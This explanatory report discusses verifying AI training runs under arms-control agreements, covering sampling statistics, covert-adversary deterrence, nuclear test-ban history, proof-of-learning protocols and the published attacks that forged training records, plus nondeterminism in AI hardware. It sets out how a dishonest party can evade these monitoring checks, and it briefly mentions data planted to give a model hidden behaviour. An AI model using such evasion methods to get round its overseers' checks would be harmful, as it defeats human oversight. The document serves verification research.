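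No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge protocol to authenticate warheads, and opportunities to do so have become rarer. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, across all kinds of weapons, and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

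Early technical work can become useful later, when politics changes. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, consider the Trilateral Initiative's draft a possible basis for future agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-armed states, even though the project has ended.

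## How strong must a proof be between rival states?

In the warhead check with ten objects, a host with nine dummies had a 19% chance of passing. Whether that is low enough depends on what the host would gain by cheating, what it would lose if caught, and what else it could tamper with. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what a dishonest party wants and can do, and a security guarantee holds only under those assumptions. Many techniques for verifying AI come from commercial settings, where the dishonest party is much weaker than a state.

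### Four kinds of opponent

The mildest case is a cloud company that cheats only to save money. When a customer pays it to train a model, it may skip some steps or train a smaller model. A check is good enough here if a convincing forgery would cost more than the honest work. That standard is too weak against a state, because a government hiding a prohibited run might be willing to spend ten times the cost of an honest run on a false record.

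A semi-honest auditor follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn the Prover's secrets from the messages it receives. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) consider the semi-honest model suitable only where the parties essentially trust each other. Secure multiparty computation is efficient under this model, but it can fail to protect the secrets if the auditor departs from the procedure.

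A rational firm will cheat if it expects to profit, so a customer can deter it by demanding a deposit that the firm forfeits when it fails a check. Suppose cheating would save the firm $1 million, and the checks expose it 10% of the time, in which case it also loses the saving. On average it gains 0.9 × $1 million and loses 0.1 × the deposit, so any deposit above $9 million makes cheating unprofitable. Weak checks are enough if the deposit is large. Deposits don't work between states, because no court can collect from a government that refuses to pay, and no sum of money is clearly worth more than a military lead.

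A state can also attack the equipment the checks depend on. It could alter chips before installation, order a domestic manufacturer to sign false attestations, or have a laboratory keep two sets of records. Researchers have sabotaged a chip design by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, leaving no added circuitry for an inspector to find. Remote attestation from such a chip proves little, and the Prover's logs are weak evidence unless something outside the Prover's control confirms them.

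As far as anyone knows, even a state cannot break SHA-256 or a well-designed zero-knowledge system. But their guarantees cover only the numbers that reach the Verifier, which may not describe the machines in the building. Baker and colleagues, who want verification to work against states determined to conceal violations, list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for security features in chips. They expect states could bypass both those features and external monitoring devices until research on them has made substantial progress.

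### Missed cheats and false alarms

A check's soundness error is the probability that it accepts a false claim, and its completeness error is the probability that it rejects a true one. In the game with the coloured balls, the completeness error was zero and the soundness error shrank with every round, but checks on training records rarely have both properties.

Suppose the Prover commits to a long training record, and the Verifier re-executes segments of it at random. If 1% of the segments are false and re-execution always exposes a false one, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true segment. The chance that 299 checks all do so is

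0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

The Verifier therefore catches the Prover with 95% probability, and the soundness error is 5%. The length of the record hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample. The number of checks needed to keep the 95% is roughly 3 divided by the share of segments that are false, so if one segment in a thousand is false, the Verifier needs about 3,000 checks.

Sampling is poor at finding a rare falsehood. If only one of a million segments is false, the Verifier has to check 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Missing 1% of a run's compute can also matter. For a run at the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 10²² FLOP, the level at which the agreement would start to require approval and monitoring.

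If faults or rounding differences also make 0.1% of honest segments fail, an honest Prover passes all 299 checks with probability 0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74, so the audit raises a false alarm about 26% of the time. If the Verifier audited 1,000 training runs, ten of them dishonest in the way described, it would catch nine or ten of the dishonest runs but also raise alarms on about 256 honest ones, so an alarm alone would be very weak evidence of cheating.

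The Verifier can demand more evidence before it accuses anyone:

| Checks | What triggers an accusation | Chance of catching a record that is 1% false | Chance of accusing an honest Prover |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 299 | One failed check | 95% | 26% |
| 299 | Two failed checks | 80% | 4% |
| 473 | Two failed checks | 95% | 8% |
| 299 | One segment that fails, then fails again when repeated | 95% | 0.03% |

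The case for repeating a failed check depends on the last row's assumption that faults occur at random. If a software quirk makes the same honest segment fail every time, repetition will not clear the Prover.

### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers contrast semi-honest parties with malicious ones, which may do anything. Aumann and Lindell considered protection against malicious parties excessive and too inefficient for many purposes. They proposed an intermediate opponent, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection. They thought this described much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment and lost reputation.

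The guarantee uses a number called the deterrence factor, ε. If a party attempts a cheat that could succeed, the honest side detects it with probability at least ε. Cheating therefore carries a known risk of detection, but it may still succeed.

One of their protocols shows how cheaply two parties can create that risk. The parties compute on private inputs using an encrypted version of the computation, which one of them prepares and could falsify. The preparer therefore makes k versions. The other party picks one at random to use and opens all the rest for inspection, so a single false version escapes with probability 1/k. A further safeguard splits each bit of the input into m random pieces. Together they give

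ε = (1 − 1/k) × (1 − 2^(1−m)).

With three versions and three pieces, ε = 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 0.9. At ε = 1/2, the protocol is only a constant factor slower than one for semi-honest parties, however large the computation.

For AI, a Verifier can accept checks that a cheat would often pass, because a secret training programme lasts for months and must escape detection every time. If each monthly audit has only a 10% chance of exposing the programme, two years of audits have a 92% chance.

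Whether such a risk deters a state depends on the stakes. Let ε be the probability of detection, G the gain from cheating and L the penalty for exposure. If exposure also wipes out the gain, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − ε) × G is greater than ε × L. At ε = 0.95, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. But a state that trained a prohibited model would still have the model after its rival found out. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever G is greater than ε × L, so the same checks deter only if the penalty is at least about 5% larger than the gain. Aumann and Lindell make a similar distinction. Under their strongest definition, a detected cheat learns nothing. They compare the weaker alternative, in which the cheat keeps what it learned, to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

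### Why a state might still take the risk

Detection deters only if consequences follow, and a failed check does not reveal its cause. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, the audit software may have a bug, or the Prover may have lied. A state could keep its false segments about as common as ordinary faults and wait for the Verifier to get used to explaining failures away. With 299 checks, the Verifier could not tell false segments from ordinary faults. It would need roughly 16,000 checks to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with a 5% chance of error either way.

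If every fault counted as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse under false accusations. The two sides need to measure the normal fault rate before the agreement starts, and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of cheating, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a violation in itself. That would stop a Prover from deliberately losing records that might incriminate it, but it would also put pressure on an honest Prover to expose secrets to clear its name.

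A state can also build a copy of the monitoring equipment, rehearse attacks on it in private and use only those that work reliably. This undermines the sampling arithmetic, which assumes that every check on a false segment detects the falsehood. An attack that defeats one check may defeat all 299 for the same reason. However, rehearsal does not help the Prover predict a random choice that the Verifier makes later, and the copy may differ from the installed device.

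Evasion can also be much harder in practice than in theory. In 1959, an American physicist calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the United States planned to test this with a small explosion for $3.2 million, but by 1965 had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because software attacks are far cheaper to rehearse than explosions.

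The hardest objection to answer is that cheating may bring a decisive gain. According to War on the Rocks, an agreement to exchange warnings about large training runs is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected such a monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring, and a state already in the agreement might cheat even if it expected to be exposed. Better checks cannot solve this, because even when ε is 1 and the Verifier detects every violation, a state still benefits from cheating if the gain exceeds the penalty. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond.

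### The gap left by undeclared computers

All these calculations concern records and machines that the Prover has declared. Cryptographers call a proof system "complete" if it accepts true claims, whether or not the Prover has declared everything. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden data centre large enough to matter. Reducing the soundness error on declared runs from 5% to one in a billion would not lower that chance, and might raise it, since stricter checks on declared chips give a cheat more reason to use undeclared ones.

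The hidden site need not be very large. At the efficiency Meta reported, 1,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. The proposals by Baker and colleagues cover only computation that uses thousands of chips for several months, so a training run could exceed the draft agreement's ceiling and still be too small to be covered. A state could also divide a run among several companies or countries. War on the Rocks describes this as a problem of accounting and attribution, because investigators may see each part without knowing that the parts belong together.

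### Three inspections or seven

States have argued before about how much doubt to accept. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the difficulty, because an underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell them apart. The United States wanted to inspect some of the sites where the cause was unclear, but the Soviet Union saw inspection as a cover for spying.

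Nobody knew how many doubtful events there would be. Richards and Zavales describe how experts meeting in Geneva in 1958, who had data from only one underground nuclear test, expected 20 to 100 doubtful events a year for explosions of 5 kilotons or more. Within months, new test data led an American seismologist to estimate 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true figure for those two countries was about zero.

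In 1960, the United States proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified events, a share it thought was enough to deter cheating. That meant about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In modern terms, if an inspection always recognised a test, the deterrence factor for one secret test would have been 0.3.

The United States asked for fewer inspections as seismology improved. Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained in a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963) that the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes of a given size had fallen by a factor of 2½, which allowed Washington to ask for only seven inspections. The Soviet number depended much less on seismology. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, withdrew the proposal in November 1961, and was again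 talking of two or three in February 1963.

The sampling arithmetic shows what was at stake. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records an estimate by William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, of 40 or 50 suspect events a year. He thought other information might eliminate as many as half. Suppose 25 remained, and inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test:

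| Secret tests among the 25 events | Chance of detection with three inspections | Chance of detection with seven inspections |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12% | 28% |
| 3 | 33% | 65% |

War on the Rocks describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The American number had some scientific basis, but no seismologist could say that a 28% chance of catching a test was enough and 12% was too little. Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that no verification system could be foolproof. He said the checks had to deter violations, and any violations they missed had to be too small to alter the military balance substantially. Applying his test to AI would require estimating how capable a model a state could build with the computation that the checks might miss, which cryptography cannot do.

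Rusk also thought that how inspections were carried out might matter more than how many there were. The two sides had not agreed on how to select tremors for inspection, how large the teams would be or how much ground they could search. They also disagreed about what the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered in conversations held without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets believed he had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

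A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a later Western offer, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year on average. Spreading them over several years might have let inspectors save visits for suspicious periods. But in July 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections, and the treaty that followed left underground testing legal. Even agreement on a number might not have been enough, since Richards and Zavales doubt that a complete ban could have won the two-thirds Senate vote it needed.

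Doubt about detection never disappeared. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a later article in *Science*, found that even extensive networks inside a country could not guarantee identification of every underground explosion. It left the decision about how much risk to accept to political and military judgment. Yet Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. By then testing underground was routine, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the talks failed.

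## Can a training record be checked by re-running parts of it?

The sampling arithmetic for audits relied on the assumption that re-running a false segment of a training record always exposes it. Computer scientists have been testing that assumption since 2021. Several kinds of false record passed the early checks, and one passed even when the Verifier repeated every step. Later protocols catch all of these false records, but researchers have tested those protocols only on small models.

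*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for commercial disputes. If a thief copies a company's model and both claim to have trained it, only the company should be able to produce a record of the training. A customer who spreads a training job over many hired computers could use the same kind of record to check that each one did its share.

### What the Prover saves and the Verifier repeats

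During training, the Prover saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which data items went into each batch, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight change. It encrypts the record so that only the Verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents anyone else from copying the record and claiming to have had it first.

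The Verifier then works through the record:

1. It examines the starting weights. Developers usually draw these at random from a standard distribution, and a statistical test shows whether the declared weights could have come from it. A Prover that started from an existing model must supply that model's record as well.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. Each of these movements is called an update.
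3. Within each epoch, meaning one full pass through the data, it picks out the few largest updates.
4. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the declared steps on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The two results rarely match exactly, because of small numerical differences between runs. The Verifier therefore accepts an update if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

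where W is the declared checkpoint, W′ is the Verifier's own result, d is the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the biggest error in an honest re-execution, but well below the distance between two models that different people trained independently.

Jia and colleagues tried this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using 50,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. Repeating all 78,000 steps gave an error of about 96%, even with the same starting weights and data order. A Verifier that re-ran the whole training and compared the final weights would therefore reject an honest Prover, so it has to restart from the declared checkpoints before the errors build up.

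The amount of computation needed depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. In this experiment, an epoch had 390 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, re-running the largest update in each epoch repeats about 26% of the training. With a checkpoint at every step, it repeats only 0.26%, but the Prover has to store far more checkpoints.

Even the check that takes less compute exposes a lot of data. The run had 200 epochs, so a Verifier that repeated one step in each would see about 40% of the pictures, by Jia and colleagues' formula. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so a Verifier that re-ran 1% of a single-pass run would see only about 1% of the text, though it would still receive full checkpoints.

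### Why forgery seemed as expensive as training

Suppose a thief has the finished weights but none of the earlier checkpoints. To build a record, the thief could work backwards, looking for earlier weights that one training step would turn into the current ones. Confirming a candidate requires computing a gradient, which is most of the computation in a training step. Going back 78,000 steps would therefore take at least as much computation as going forward 78,000 steps.

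The thief might try to save work by taking bigger steps backwards, but the errors grew quickly when Jia and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The thief would also have to arrive at starting weights that look random, and the weights the researchers reached by working backwards failed the statistical test.

A thief working forwards could train a new model briefly from a random start, then join its record to a short record that begins with the stolen model. Every step would be genuine except the one at the join, but there the weights would jump from one model to an unrelated one. A Verifier that checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the join. A Verifier that checked the largest updates would find it at once, which is the main reason for choosing them.

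Jia and colleagues presented the claim about working backwards as a conjecture because they knew of no way to prove it. They also noticed that a forger who knew how many updates the Verifier would check could defeat their selection rule by producing that many large, legitimate ones. They suggested adding some random checks. More generally, a forger can succeed with an incorrect record if it passes the Verifier's checks.

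### How two groups forged records

The original paper allowed a forger to alter the training data, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They invented the checkpoints, then adjusted the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until re-execution gave results within the tolerance. This disproved the assumption that nobody could find data to fit false checkpoints without a lot of computation.

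The forged records passed for ResNet-20, for a larger classifier, ResNet-50, and for a third model trained on ten categories from ImageNet, a collection of more detailed photographs. On CIFAR-10, forged records passed if they had more than about 1,000 steps, and took less time than honest training if they had fewer than about 6,000. If the time rises in proportion to the number of steps, the shortest successful forgery took about a sixth of the honest training time, compared with about 38% for ResNet-50 and 3% for the ImageNet model. The method also worked with images that the honest trainer had never used, so comparing the two datasets would not have revealed the forgery.

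Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including several of the original team, then re-examined both papers in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the spoof by Zhang and colleagues depended on lenient settings. For ResNet-50, these were 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between independent models. When Fang and colleagues cut both figures by a factor of ten, the spoof stopped working. Since the Verifier should choose these settings, they considered this weakness easy to fix.

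Using the same ResNet models, they then reported two failures in the original protocol that stricter settings did not fix. One came from applying a single fixed tolerance to every step. Honest updates are much larger than the tolerance, but if every update in a false record is far smaller than it, the Verifier's result will always be close enough to the recorded one. These records passed even though the Verifier re-ran every update.

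This forgery required no training. Fang and colleagues calculate that inventing a checkpoint takes no more compute than one forward pass through the model, while an honest training step takes about as much as three forward passes. With ten steps between checkpoints, the forgery would take at most about a thirtieth of the compute of honest training.

The other failure came from assuming that the largest updates represent the rest. A forger who knew that the Verifier would check the five largest updates per epoch made five large, genuine ones and invented the others, so the Verifier picked the genuine updates every time. With ten steps between checkpoints, the forger would have to do real training for only 50 of the 390 steps in an epoch, or about 13%.

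Fang and colleagues proposed scaling the tolerance to the size of the update. A re-executed update would pass only if its distance from the declared one was smaller than the size of the updates, which also limits the angle between them. This rule stopped all the spoofs known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones.

None of these spoofs was a correct alternative history. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly from different random starts, the distance between the finished models' weight vectors was greater than the length of the vectors. At the points in training they examined, no single training image moved one model's weights closer to another's. Finding a second, genuine path to the same weights therefore seems hard, though nobody has proved this. Fang and colleagues concluded that a proof would require a better theory of training, and recommended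 that the Prover commit to all its data before the check begins.

### Why a treaty needs the original record

Unlike a thief who steals a company's model, a state hiding a treaty violation is not trying to save computation. It also has advantages that the thief lacks. It ran the training, so it has the genuine checkpoints, the random numbers and the original data, and it can change one part of the record and leave the rest intact.

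Suppose a state trains a model on ordinary text and a secret collection of weapons research, then finds a way to reach the same final weights by training on ordinary text alone. A record of the second run would be correct in every step and would pass any proof-of-learning check, but it would give a false account of where the model came from.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore requires more than a training history that could have produced the model. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory, and inspectors visit a random sample of chips to collect hashes of these copies. For each copy, the Prover must produce a training transcript that leads to it, and the two sides check that no other valid transcript could have done so. This task is the proof-of-training-transcript problem. A saved copy with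 no matching transcript would suggest an undeclared run.

Linking the record to chips addresses a weakness of proof-of-learning, where all the evidence comes from the Prover's own files. But it depends on the chips keeping accurate logs, and a state might be able to interfere with them. Shavit pointed out that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. He described what the transcript check had to achieve, but its design remained an open problem.

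### Proof of training data

Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) attempted a partial solution in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They concentrate on showing which data produced a given set of weights, and leave out the harder task of verifying every training setting. Their protocol has to make it infeasible for the Prover to find a different dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training, and it has to expose invented checkpoints.

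It begins before training. The Prover hashes each item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result to obtain a seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

Here d₁ to dₙ are the data items and H is the hash function. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights, the order of the data and a small set of items to hold out of training. The Prover chooses r, which lets it run several experiments on the same data.

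Changing a single character in the dataset produces a new seed, which gives an unrelated starting point and data order. If a Prover later removes the weapons research from its declared dataset, the resulting order will therefore not match the one it used. The Prover also cannot easily design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, as Zhang and colleagues did, because it cannot know in advance when each item will come up or what the weights will be by then.

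The Prover could try one false dataset after another, hoping that training ends at the right weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary neural networks. The units in a 100-unit layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. These swaps alone give about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent versions of the model, and training from a random start could end near any of them. The argument assumes that the equivalent versions lie far apart, and it fails for simple linear models, which reach the same weights from any start.

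### The memorisation test

Re-executing every segment would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues needed a cheaper test for all the segments and found one in a side effect of training. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For a data item d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out items at W − loss on d at W.

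In honestly reported training runs, the average memorisation of a segment's text peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then declined. An invented checkpoint would not show this pattern, because the model would not have trained on the declared text.

The Verifier measures how much memorisation jumps from one checkpoint to the next. If it samples items from the wrong segment, about half should have a jump above the median for the whole dataset. Suppose it samples 100 items from the declared segment and 65 have jumps above that median. A count that high would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the declared order is very probably right.

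A related test puts an upper limit on how much declared text the Prover skipped. The Verifier finds the level below which 10% of held-out items fall. Skipped items should behave like held-out items, so if the Prover skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of the segment's items should fall below that level. If only 2% do, the Prover skipped at most about 20%. A high limit doesn't prove that the Prover skipped anything, but the Verifier can use it to choose where to look more closely.

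The whole check then runs as follows:

1. The Verifier recomputes the seed from the hashes and confirms the starting weights and data order.
2. It applies the memorisation tests to a small sample of text from every segment.
3. It looks for sudden changes in the loss on held-out text and for unusually large or small updates.
4. It re-executes the suspicious segments and a few others chosen at random.

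For the last step, the protocol divides the error by the average size of the two updates. This stops a record made of tiny updates from passing automatically, as it did under the fixed tolerance.

### Results on small language models

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 8.8 billion tokens over 18,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments. They then created false records and applied the tests, using 1% of the data for most of the memorisation checks.

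| False record | Memorisation tests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined after the ninth checkpoint | Memorisation of earlier text stops abruptly at the join | One very large update |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The usual peak is missing | The held-out loss can look normal |
| Undeclared text added to one segment: 50% more of the same kind, or 5% more in the form of computer code | No sign | An unusually large update; re-execution gives different weights |
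| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's text skipped | Even the small omission stands out | Re-execution should confirm it |

The memorisation pattern also appeared in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

The third row of the table matters most for a treaty because a state that wants to exceed a computation limit or conceal a dangerous dataset has a reason to train on more than it declares. The memorisation tests cannot detect undeclared text because the Verifier does not have that text to test, so the Verifier has to look for unusual updates and re-execute parts of the training.

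Choi and colleagues put the compute needed for their new tests at 1.3% of the original training run, but that figure leaves out re-execution. In the GPT-2 experiment, each re-executed segment would add about 5.6%, so re-running two of the 18 segments would bring the total to about 12%. A longer run with more checkpoints would have smaller segments that each take less compute to repeat, but the Verifier would have to re-run more of them to have the same chance of finding a single false one.

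The protocol is much better at checking that training stayed within a computation limit than at checking that particular documents were left out. Increasing the text in one of the 18 segments by half would raise the total computation by less than 3%, so a Prover that wanted to exceed a limit by a wide margin would have to add a great deal of text to many segments. Re-running a few at random would probably expose it. The claim that none of the documents on a secret list was in the training data is far harder to check, because a few added documents would barely change the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect the use of particular copyrighted works or a small amount of data added to plant a hidden behaviour.

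### Cheats and disclosures that remain

A dishonest Prover could still make small changes to the weights directly. It could also misreport its settings, for instance by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it declared, which might shrink an update that would otherwise have looked suspicious. Choi and colleagues do not know whether this can work without making the model worse. They also warn that several kinds of cheating might hide one another. If a Prover skips some declared text and trains on the same amount of undeclared text, the update may look normal in size. The test for skipped text should catch a large substitution, but it might miss a small one.

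The protocol also relies on the Verifier to keep the Prover's data, code and checkpoints confidential. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover could send the Verifier only hashes and supply the full files to an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Needing such a cluster would bring back the double trust problem from warhead inspections.

The cluster would also need hardware that could reproduce the Prover's training. Choi and colleagues suggest that if the Prover used rare or secret chips, the Verifier could ask it to re-run a chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. The two sides could repeat this until the segments between checkpoints were small enough for the Verifier to check.

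OVIG, a more recent protocol, checks signals in the gradients. It assumes that most members of a committee of verifiers are honest, and it does not keep the training data private in a dispute. Firms distributing a training job might accept both conditions. Rival states would struggle to agree on the committee's members, and an honest state accused of cheating would have to reveal its data to clear itself.

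### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and scale

The most serious gap is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training data depends on the weights at each stage, so the Prover cannot hash it in advance to obtain the seed. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to this kind of training, yet Shavit lists the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning among the things a treaty might regulate. A Verifier could in principle re-run a segment and generate the answers again, but would lose the protection against a carefully constructed false training history.

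If the data arrives in large batches, the Prover can hash each batch and derive a new seed before training on it. The same approach could cover synthetic text that a model generated before training began, but none of the experiments tested this. Synthetic text can be repetitive, and if the held-out items closely resemble the training items, the difference that the memorisation test measures might shrink. The transcript also does not record the computation used to generate the text, which the European Commission's counting rule includes. Checking that computation would require another record, for the model that generated the text.

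Long chains of records, such as those left by repeated fine-tuning, also make honest Provers more likely to fail verification. Jia and colleagues note that the probabilities of passing multiply along the chain. If each honest record passes 95% of the time, a chain of five passes only about 77% of the time.

No published test of these protocols comes close to frontier scale. By the standard formula, the GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of the draft agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. The stronger memorisation in larger models is encouraging, but Choi and colleagues also found that the effect weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The test may therefore be least reliable for the segments closest to the finished model.

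## What if the hardware does not repeat its results exactly?

Two honest runs of the same program on AI chips often give slightly different results because of the way computers add numbers. Every protocol for checking training records therefore allows some difference between the declared result and the repeated one.

### Why the order of addition matters

AI chips use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and a scale, so the chips round after every operation. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

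Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order with 32-bit numbers and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.390625, but adding 0.2 before the long number gives 23.375.

A chip multiplies large matrices by splitting long sums among thousands of units and combining their partial results. How the sums are split depends on the kernel (the program that carries out one operation on the chip), the type of chip and the number of chips. Srivastava and colleagues got the same model every time they repeated a training run on one type of Nvidia chip, but they got three different models on three types of chip, even with the same software, data order and random numbers.

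Batching adds more variation once a model is in use. A server groups users' requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and kernels often split sums differently for different batch sizes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in a batch can even affect which weights process a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter model. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, yet it produced 80 different answers. A rounding difference can change which of two closely matched tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

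### What a tolerance lets through

A Verifier can allow for this noise by accepting results that are close enough, but some dishonest changes affect the results just as little. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on two widely used software packages. Switching packages changed the results about as much as compressing the model's working memory of earlier tokens to 8 bits. A Verifier that accepted both packages would therefore have to accept the compression too.

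Fang and colleagues found that false training records made of tiny updates could pass a check with a fixed tolerance. Researchers have tried to close this gap either by making honest runs agree exactly or by measuring the noise precisely enough to leave little room for cheating.

### Removing the noise from training

In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the Prover trains with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. This rounding usually removes small differences between chips. It can fail when a number lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values, because one chip may round it up and another down. The Prover therefore logs which way it rounded such numbers, and the Verifier follows the log wherever its own rounding would differ.

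The researchers trained ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 (117 million). The final weights matched exactly for every pairing of three Nvidia chip types, so the Verifier can compare hashes without allowing for small differences. The procedure took the Prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training and the Verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. The compressed log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run on 15 trillion tokens would produce about 600 petabytes of logs, and a larger model would need more per token. Nearly all of this data goes unused, since the Verifier used only about 20 entries per step. Coarser rounding removed the need for any corrections in these tests but made training slower.

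The log also lets the Prover choose rounding directions that lead to a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the Prover could choose only among models that correct training might have produced, and they found that these differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. They leave a full analysis to future work.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid the log by fixing the order of addition. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. Their software library, RepOps, computes many entries at once but always adds the terms within an entry in the same order. This leaves some of the chip's capacity idle, especially when the matrices are small. They measured the extra time against standard software:

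| Model | Nvidia chip | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, an older chip | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The overhead for a modern developer would probably be higher than these figures. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually train with shorter ones to save memory and computation. It also works on only one chip at a time. A large training run combines gradients from thousands of chips, which adds another set of sums that the software would have to perform in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to work across chips but have not implemented it.

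### Settling a dispute with one operation

If honest runs agree exactly, a small computer can judge between two large ones. Suppose two companies train the same model for a million steps and report different weights. In Verde, a referee finds the disagreement as follows:

1. Each company sends the hashes of 100 checkpoints, one for every 10,000 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differ.
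2. The companies repeat the 10,000 steps before that point and send 100 new hashes, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps. Repeating those narrows it to one.
3. For that step, each company sends hashes that cover the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. If the companies agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee repeats the operation. If they disagree on the inputs or on which operation comes next, the referee can check the earlier hashes or the model's design instead.

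Each company repeats about 1% of the training. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search through a Merkle tree of checkpoints, and a trainer that refuses to answer fails the audit.

Verde always identifies the correct result if at least one company is honest. It can't detect a false claim that both companies make, because it only settles disputes between them. A customer can reduce this risk by hiring unconnected companies, but under a treaty, the Prover's data and code would have to be loaded onto a second computer that the Verifier trusts. Repeating the whole run would also double the computation.

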